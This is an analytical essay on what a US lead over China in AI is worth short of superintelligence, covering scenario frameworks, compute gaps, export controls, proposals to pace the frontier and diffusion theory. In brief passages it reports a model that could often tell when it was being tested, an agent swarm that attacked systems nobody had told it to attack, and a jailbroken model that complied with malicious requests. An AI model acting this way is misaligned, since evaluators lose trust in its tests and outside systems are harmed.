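# What a national lead in AI is worth short of superintelligence: medicines, education, industry and lasting advantage

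## What a national AI lead is and what "short of superintelligence" means

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks and can improve itself. In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems in the US government, described a future in which the United States leads China in AI but nobody reaches superintelligence. They wrote that the United States would then have time to develop new medicines, expand education, revive lagging industries and entrench its advantage. Entrenching the advantage means making it last after rivals have matched the original technology.

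Sullivan and Feldman call this future World Six, one of eight in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that the website Kritik Bakış reprinted. They make the claim about medicines, schools and industry in a single sentence. They do not estimate how long the window would stay open or how much the leader could get done in it, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to make both estimates.

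### Models, compute and adoption

People use the word "lead" for at least three things, and a country can be ahead in one while it trails in another. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that this is partly because they confuse the gap between the two countries' models with gaps in everything else that seems relevant to an "AI race".

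An AI lead, in the strict sense, is a lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It is usually measured in months between one country's best models and its rival's. The United States is ahead. Jake Sullivan put its lead at about six months at a Harvard forum in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

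The American lead in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, looks much larger. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), they estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations gives older, national figures in *The AI Balance of Power*, writing that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China 15 percent. But Sullivan told the Harvard audience that although China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, smuggling and remote access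 bring its effective share closer to 40 percent.

China has the better claim to be ahead in adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use AI, but the evidence is thinner, and of the three leads this is the hardest to rank with confidence. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, lists more than 100 million daily users for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them, which helps them spread abroad. However, downloaded models may go unused, factory robots need not run on AI, and none of these figures measures how much work AI does inside firms.

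### Eight worlds from three questions

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions with two possible answers each, which makes eight combinations. One of these, World Six, is about a lead in models.

They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or to what they call bounded and jagged intelligence. "Bounded" means that progress eventually meets limits, at least for a while. "Jagged" means that it is uneven, so a system may be superb at mathematics or coding and poor at judgement or physical work. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. Copying is easy if rivals can steal a model, get good results from older chips, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is hard if capability depends on things that are harder to transfer, such as proprietary hardware, institutional know-how and unusual datasets. Finally, they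 ask whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it expects to imitate American models later. They acknowledge that the answers are matters of degree and that American policy affects them, since tighter export controls on chips make copying harder.

The superintelligence question divides the eight worlds most deeply because superintelligence might give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out how believers think a country would get one. Once AI can do AI research without human help, each improvement speeds up the next, so even a small initial lead keeps growing until rivals cannot close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and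 defences that let it disable opponents cheaply. On this reasoning, a few months' lead could be worth almost any sacrifice. The writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, instead expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

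Without superintelligence, this mechanism no longer applies, and a lead is worth whatever a country can do with somewhat better AI while the lead lasts. That is the situation in Worlds Five to Eight.

In World Five, copying is hard and China is racing, so the two countries compete to innovate over a long period. Sullivan and Feldman advise the United States to maintain research spending (though not at emergency levels), keep export controls, support robotics and advanced manufacturing over many years, and get capable systems into wide use before Chinese ones are established. World Six is the same except that China is not racing and instead works on applications and cheap versions of American breakthroughs. This leaves the United States free to work on safety and the fair distribution of the gains, and to share its systems selectively with partners while keeping the critical parts at home.

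The advice changes in Worlds Seven and Eight, where copying is easy. In World Seven, where China is also racing, no country can keep a breakthrough to itself, so the contest depends on diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use at home and abroad. The United States has to innovate at least as fast as China and also pay for data centres and networks in other countries. It may do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its models than to guard them. In World Eight, China is not racing. AI then resembles earlier technologies such as 5G mobile networks, and private investors fund frontier development only as far as they expect revenue from it. Washington's job is to make American and allied systems the default that other countries build on.

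So time favours the leader in only one of the four worlds, and that world requires two favourable answers at once. Those answers may change. Sullivan and Feldman say of World Two, the superintelligent counterpart of World Six, that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States got there first. The same could happen on a smaller scale in World Six, because visible gains in drugs and factories from the American lead would give China more reason to join the race.

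### Three ways to be short of superintelligence

Sullivan and Feldman write mostly as if AI would fall short of superintelligence because progress levels off. It could also fall short in two other ways, and the leader would have a different amount of time in each.

If progress does level off, the leader's hospitals, schools and factories can reorganise around AI without worrying that next year's model will make the work obsolete, and they may have decades to do it. But rivals can also catch up once the technology stops improving, so the leader may not stay ahead for long unless copying is hard for reasons that outlast the slowdown.

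States or companies could also choose to stop. If only the leader stops, its lead limits how long it can do so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in a passage that Qian quotes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. A six-month lead therefore allows a halt of at most six months, after which no lead remains. A joint halt would freeze the gap between the models for as long as both sides complied. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed something like this in 2026, a US-Chinese pause in frontier research lasting a couple of years. Commenting on the plan, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier work ended at once, provided that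 someone builds the data centres. Until such a pause expired or one party broke it, the leader could spend its compute on applications without falling behind.

Superintelligence may also not have arrived yet, as is the case in December 2026. This makes planning awkward because nobody knows when this period will end. The leader also has to divide its chips and talent between using today's models and building the next ones, and fear of a decisive strategic advantage encourages it to build. Any benefit that arrives after superintelligence will fall in one of Worlds One to Four, where other considerations dominate.

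### How contested the premise is

The argument over how long AI will remain short of superintelligence became much sharper in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Five days later the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecast timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

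All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team with no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The group's record and the evidence are both reasons to hold these dates loosely. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported in January 2026 that the group's model then put superintelligence at 2034. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from the METR report as proprietary, and OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress when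 it applied a similar measure to its own models.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed course within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Going from there to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and METR's numbers don't cover that step. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up that others credit to AI assistance. To check informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster, Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median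 answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times.

Other sceptics reach similar conclusions by other routes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet. In September 2026 Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of every well-specified task would bring no sudden jump, because the work between those tasks can't be specified and people would still have to do it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under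 50 percent, "but not so far under".

The case against an imminent intelligence explosion does not establish that AI progress will level off, as World Six strictly requires. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Most of this dispute is over whether superintelligence comes next year or much later.

### Who gets the benefit, and when

Suppose the leading country has time to use its AI on medicines, schools and factories before any superintelligence arrives. How much of the result stays in that country depends partly on whether the result is a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Scientific knowledge is the usual example. If a laboratory publishes the finding that blocking a certain protein slows a disease, any scientist can build on it without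 using it up. A patented pill based on that finding is not a public good, because only one patient can take it and the patent lets the company stop others from making the drug for a limited time. Even then, the company holds the patent, and its home country gains through wages, taxes and profits, and perhaps through earlier access for its patients.

An open-weight AI model is close to a public good, because copying the file leaves no less for anyone else, though the chips needed to run it are still scarce. A model that its developer keeps private and rents out is an ordinary commercial product.

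A government that wants more of the benefit at home can use industrial policy, which builds up chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, tariffs or rules. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States already does a good deal of this for AI without using the name. They regard export controls and investment restrictions as an implicit subsidy because these hold back American firms' strongest competitors, and tax credits and federal contracts add to it. These tools are indirect because companies hold the lead. According to Segal, the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States had passed $109 billion in 2024.

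The length of a lead should be compared with conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a better model into a result in the world, such as an approved drug or a working factory. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead in models and needs *C* months for the conversion, while its rival needs *R* months once it has an equally good model. The leader's result arrives *C* months after the leader gets its model and the rival's arrives after *L* + *R* months, so the leader's head start is *L* + *R* − *C* months.

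If both countries convert at the same speed, the head start is *L*. With a six-month lead and an eight-year conversion, the leader gets its drug after eight years and the rival gets an equivalent one six months later. If the rival needs only seven years, it finishes six months before the leader, despite starting with worse AI. The leader has the finished result before its rival has the model only if conversion takes less time than the lead lasts. The formula overstates the leader's advantage when the result is a public good, since the rival can then copy it and skip most of its own conversion.

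If superintelligence is only delayed, its arrival sets a further deadline. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that, by around the end of 2027, AI will outperform the experts who run drug programmes. An eight-year programme begun in December 2026 would then be about a year old.

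## The case that a lead opens a window for lasting advantage

A lead in AI could be worth more than a head start on particular drugs or factories. Some people think a country could use the extra time to build a position that rivals would struggle to overcome, and to make AI safer. Sullivan and Feldman make this case cautiously in their account of World Six, while Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, make it more boldly.

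### What Sullivan and Feldman would do with the window

Sullivan and Feldman think that in World Six, where copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States would have "a comfortable lead", and they would want it to use AI for lifesaving medicines, education and industries that have fallen behind. They judge AI policy by whether it strengthens national security, democratic values and broadly shared prosperity, so they also want the government to make sure most people share in the gains.

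The government would have to rely on indirect tools such as tax credits and federal contracts, and Sullivan and Feldman do not say which tools would suit medicine, education or industry. One obstacle they identify is that many leading American laboratories are betting on superintelligence and spending on enormous training runs rather than on safe and widespread use. In World Six that bet would fail, and hospitals, schools and factories would need more of the companies' attention than they get now.

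Abroad, Washington would invite partners into an American AI ecosystem and give them access to models, data and infrastructure, while keeping the critical elements at home. A partner's health ministry could, for example, use a model that runs in an American data centre without holding the model's parameters. Sullivan and Feldman do not list the critical elements, but wherever copying is hard, they advise the leader to defend the inputs and know-how that produce further advances, such as chips and skilled people. For World Two, they also say the United States should stop China from buying the intellectual property of American AI companies that fail. The same precaution would make sense in World Six.

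With no rival close behind, the United States could take the time to check that its systems are safe and consistent with democratic values before spreading them widely. Sullivan and Feldman see this risk management as a source of legitimacy, though others often treat it as a hindrance. Legitimacy matters for entrenchment because partners have to choose to stay. Sullivan and Feldman warn that in World Two, other countries would doubt whether Washington would use such concentrated power responsibly. A milder form of that doubt could push partners in World Six towards cheap Chinese alternatives.

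### Anthropic's argument that a lead can feed on itself

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the most developed case that a lead can grow. It compares two possible futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because it adopts AI faster.

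The argument starts from compute. Anthropic holds that most past gains in AI came from using more of it, and that companies also need it to serve their customers. The United States and its allies have more and better chips, so they should be able to train better models and run them for more people.

A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to get a better model out of each chip. For this reason, Anthropic doubts that scarcity will make Chinese laboratories inventive enough to catch up. The advantage grows as models do more of the research, because the best model then helps build its successor. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which would extend a lead in AI to those fields.

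Anthropic argues that a large lead also makes the United States and its allies more appealing partners. As more countries join them, the market for American AI grows, and so does the group of countries that sets the rules for the technology. The lead also attracts the best scientists, who go where the most advanced work is. Anthropic argues that this larger coalition strengthens the lead in turn.

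The claim about scientists has some support. Qian cites research that found that 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. But Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, so researchers may be staying for the money as well as to work at the frontier. The claim about countries is weaker, because in Anthropic's own worse scenario many countries choose Chinese systems that are slightly less capable but cheaper.

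### Locking in 12 to 24 months

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act quickly. It puts the present lead at several months at least, and says the lead is not longer because Chinese laboratories obtain American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and use distillation to reproduce what American models can do. If both stopped, America's advantage in computing power would give it a longer lead in models. China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the interval to set rules for AI.

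Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that allows a rough check. IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Ending distillation would therefore bring the lead only to the bottom of Anthropic's range. To reach 24 months, the United States would have to widen the gap in compute, or American models would have to speed up research much more than Chinese ones do.

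Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking tools and to spend more on enforcing them. The law covers the sale of chips but not remote use of them, a loophole the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close in January 2026. The Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks", in which laboratories collect a model's outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts, are illegal. And it wants the government to promote American AI abroad, so that other countries build on it before Chinese systems become established.

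Anthropic thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, because American companies have the best models, the most chips and far more money just as AI is beginning to speed up its own development. If that process multiplies whatever lead a country has when it begins, a lead gained now is worth more than the same lead gained later. As evidence that the acceleration has begun, Anthropic points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is evidence that the model is very capable, but it does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

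The breakaway had not happened by July. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. This is consistent with Anthropic's paper, in which the opportunity depended on new policies, but it also means the American advantage in chips was not enough to make the lead grow.

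### How much of the argument applies without superintelligence

Only part of Anthropic's case applies to World Six. The company expects transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028, and it regards the Chinese government as highly motivated to take the lead. This resembles Sullivan and Feldman's World One, in which superintelligence is achievable and both countries race. In Anthropic's account, the lead grows mainly because AI improves AI, and bounded AI would do much less of that. Advantages in compute, allies and talent could still help the United States stay ahead in World Six, but there would be no reason for its lead to widen every year, and China could narrow it once American models stopped improving.

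The value of a lead also depends on the kind of benefit. Anthropic expects a government to field a new hacking or drone-swarm capability within weeks of getting the model. If the lead were 18 months and fielding the capability took one month, the leader would have it 17 months before its rival had the model. If a drug took eight years to develop, the rival would have an equally good model for most of that time and, working at the same speed, would finish only 18 months behind. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for security and weaker for the medicines, schools and factories that Sullivan and Feldman have in mind.

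Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells access to frontier models, so tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would enlarge its market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the American race and preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The company's reasoning may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims that rest on its judgement alone, such as the upper end of its range and its choice of 2026 as the decisive year.

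### Benefits as a goal and benefits as a bargaining tool

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had already proposed a political strategy for using a lead. Most of the essay is about what powerful AI could do for people, which he later summed up in *The Adolescence of Technology* as enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning. But he also argued in the 2024 essay that democracies would have to act deliberately to come out ahead, and he called his plan for this an "entente".

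In the entente, a coalition of democracies first gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It then uses AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei calls these the stick and the carrot. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain than by competing. Amodei hoped that democracies could make a temporary lead last this way, and called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

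Delivering the benefits of AI widely can conflict with using them to extend a lead. Suppose an American company uses AI to develop a cheap treatment for malaria. A government that mainly wanted to deliver benefits would get the drug to as many patients as possible, including those in countries friendly to China. A government that followed the entente strictly would have a reason to make its help depend on a country's support for the coalition, since an offer open to everyone gives no country a reason to join. The two aims conflict only over countries that would not have joined anyway.

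The benefits a coalition offers also have to be ones it can withhold. It can refuse access to private models, data centres or patented drugs, but not to published science or open-weight models, because they are public goods or close to it. So a government that relied on benefits to hold its coalition together would have some incentive to publish less.

Sullivan and Feldman would use AI both to help with global public health and development and to extend American military, economic and diplomatic advantages over China. In their World Six scenario they lean towards delivering benefits, because the United States is already comfortably ahead. Anthropic leans towards extending the advantage, and treats worldwide adoption of American AI as part of a contest with China. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente altogether because he thinks nobody could control the AI at the end of such a race.

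### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Supporters of a long lead also say it makes AI safer. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Washington would have more influence over Chinese safety practices if the United States were well ahead.

Its evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese laboratories are. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that it matters who leads, but they don't show that American companies become more careful as their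 lead grows.

American companies also face pressure from one another, which a lead over China doesn't relieve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it could often tell when it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. While a company holds back, its rivals can take its customers, investors and researchers. Turning a national lead into time for safety would therefore probably require an agreement or a law covering all the American companies.

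Amodei (2026) proposed such coordination in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models for these dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to fix weaknesses in monitoring and containment, study alignment (getting models to act as people intend), look inside models to explain their behaviour,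 and improve tests.

Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible because he holds that they can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian sees a trap in this because there is no agreed size at which the lead would be enough, so there is always a reason to enlarge it. One way to do so is to let AI speed up AI research, the process Amodei wants to restrain. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

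### What Anthropic's training delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He argues instead for slowing down enough to steer safely, and on 30 November he announced some first steps. He proposes a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and try out its own 14-day waiting period.

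According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

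The effect is so small because research and development continue in the meantime, and because pretraining is a much smaller part of the work than it used to be. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. The six weeks may still help with security and alignment for this model, but they do little to slow the field and so use up very little of the American lead.

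Lifland expects waiting periods to cause longer delays. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule as AI took over AI research, superhuman AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60 to 90-day rule that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. Even the longest delay is shorter than the lead Amodei attributes to the United States, so by these estimates the country could adopt the 60 to 90-day rule and stay ahead.

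Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic has given up. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. Independent evaluators inside the company could verify such claims, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

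Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

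If the United States slowed down alone, it might lose less of its lead than people expect. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, through distillation and through datasets and techniques that become cheaper after American laboratories have paid to develop them. Cutting American compute would also shorten the lead less than proportionally. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

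Releasing finished models later might not shrink the lead, since Chinese laboratories would have to wait for them too. The delay would give companies more time to test the models, but it would not slow the development of more capable ones inside the laboratories. American hospitals and schools would also get the benefits later, unless they were among a few selected partners with early access.

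## The case that adoption matters more than leading

In arguing for a long lead, Anthropic assumes that the country with the best models will also get the most out of them. But in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that when new technologies changed which country was strongest, the winner was the one that spread them most widely through its own economy, even though another country had often led in inventing them.

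### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. Under the standard definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology is useful in most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts people to invent other things that go with it. The gains arrive slowly because they depend on those other inventions. An electric motor does little for a factory until somebody has designed machines around it, rearranged the building and trained the staff, and every industry has to work out these changes for itself.

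Ding thinks the largest gains from a new technology come decades after it first appears and across the whole economy, when many countries already have it. Countries then differ in how well they adapt it, which he traces to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, training programmes and professional bodies that produce large numbers of engineers who can make the technology work in ordinary firms. In older theories of how great powers rise, a country pulls ahead by dominating a new, fast-growing "leading sector" while it is young and collecting the profits until others catch up. A government that believed this would put its money into its best laboratories and guard their discoveries.

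He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States overtook Britain, but Germany did not. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in 1870 was $3,190 in Britain, $2,445 in the United States and $1,839 in Germany, in 1990 dollars. His estimates for 1913 were $5,301 in the United States, $4,921 in Britain and $3,648 in Germany.

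Germany dominated new industries before the First World War, but the United States did better economically. Germany made roughly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and its electrical firms were among the strongest. The United States was strong in machine tools that cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. The method spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and Ding reports that by 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. He credits America's large supply of mechanical engineers. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, helped firms agree on common standards.

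The United States had other advantages that are hard to separate from engineering skill. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that the most distinctive feature of American manufactured exports in this period was their heavy use of natural resources, which grew between 1880 and 1920. American factories may have prospered partly because their materials were cheap. Wright also found that Americans had plentiful minerals mainly because they exploited their deposits more thoroughly than other countries did. That took skilled people, so his evidence does not refute Ding, but a country can be good at mining without adopting machine tools quickly. Maddison's figures raise a smaller doubt, because output per person grew 2.2-fold in the United States and 2.0-fold in Germany, which leaves Ding only a modest difference in growth to explain.

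If AI spreads as slowly as the technologies Ding studied, a lead of a few months matters little. If adoption takes the leader ten years, a rival that starts six months later catches up by taking just 5 percent less time.

In the book, Ding judges the United States "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI" than China, because American computer scientists are more likely to work throughout the economy. He had already argued in a 2023 article that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them. His theory therefore doesn't imply that the government that talks most about adoption will have the advantage.

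### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND apply similar reasoning to security and diplomacy as well as the economy. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they describe five contests between the United States and China. One is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that they say could outthink the smartest humans. Three more are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy without mass unemployment, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses. They call the fifth a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead on AGI but is in a much weaker position in the other four.

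Kahl and Mitre say American security agencies have no early access to the latest models, buy slowly and resist changing how they work, while China obliges its civilian companies to share technology with the military. If they are right, a lead of several months could run out before the Pentagon used it. Their account casts doubt on Anthropic's expectation that governments will turn new models into weapons within weeks.

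Kahl and Mitre still want strict export controls and better security at American laboratories, so they evidently think the lead in models is worth protecting. They also don't say how much each contest is worth. A country ahead in one and behind in four could still be better off if that one mattered enough.

Kahl took the argument further in January 2026 with *The Myth of the AI Race*, which predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would sell the most advanced services, while Chinese ones would spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Neither country would win outright, because an advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another. Kahl worries that the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China makes this split more likely.

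### Why adoption may be slow

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption of those products by people and organisations are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. They also argue that the large economic effects will take decades even if the models keep improving quickly.

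In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) illustrated the slowest stage with factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which didn't help much. The gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and laid out the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. Narayanan thinks AI will need a similar reorganisation and that it has hardly begun even in software, where people have adopted AI fastest. He says writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and AI has not shortened the rest. Even if AI made that third instantaneous, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before.

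He also reports a technical obstacle. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that gets 70 percent of tasks right is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 percent, because a company can limit it to those tasks. If it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, somebody has to check all its work.

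Estimates of how fast AI is spreading depend on what one counts and from when. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that working-age Americans took up AI faster than they had the personal computer or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) looks at firms and counts from an earlier point, the first usable product, which for AI it takes to be the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By October 2026, 24 percent of American businesses with employees were using AI. That is close to the share of workers who used a computer seven years after the first PCs, and well ahead of electricity, which supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896. On this measure, AI is spreading quickly, but only about as fast as the PC did.

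Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people who barely use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made the choice automatic, and use rose sharply. That complicates their argument, because a change to one product removed a barrier that might have looked like slow human habit.

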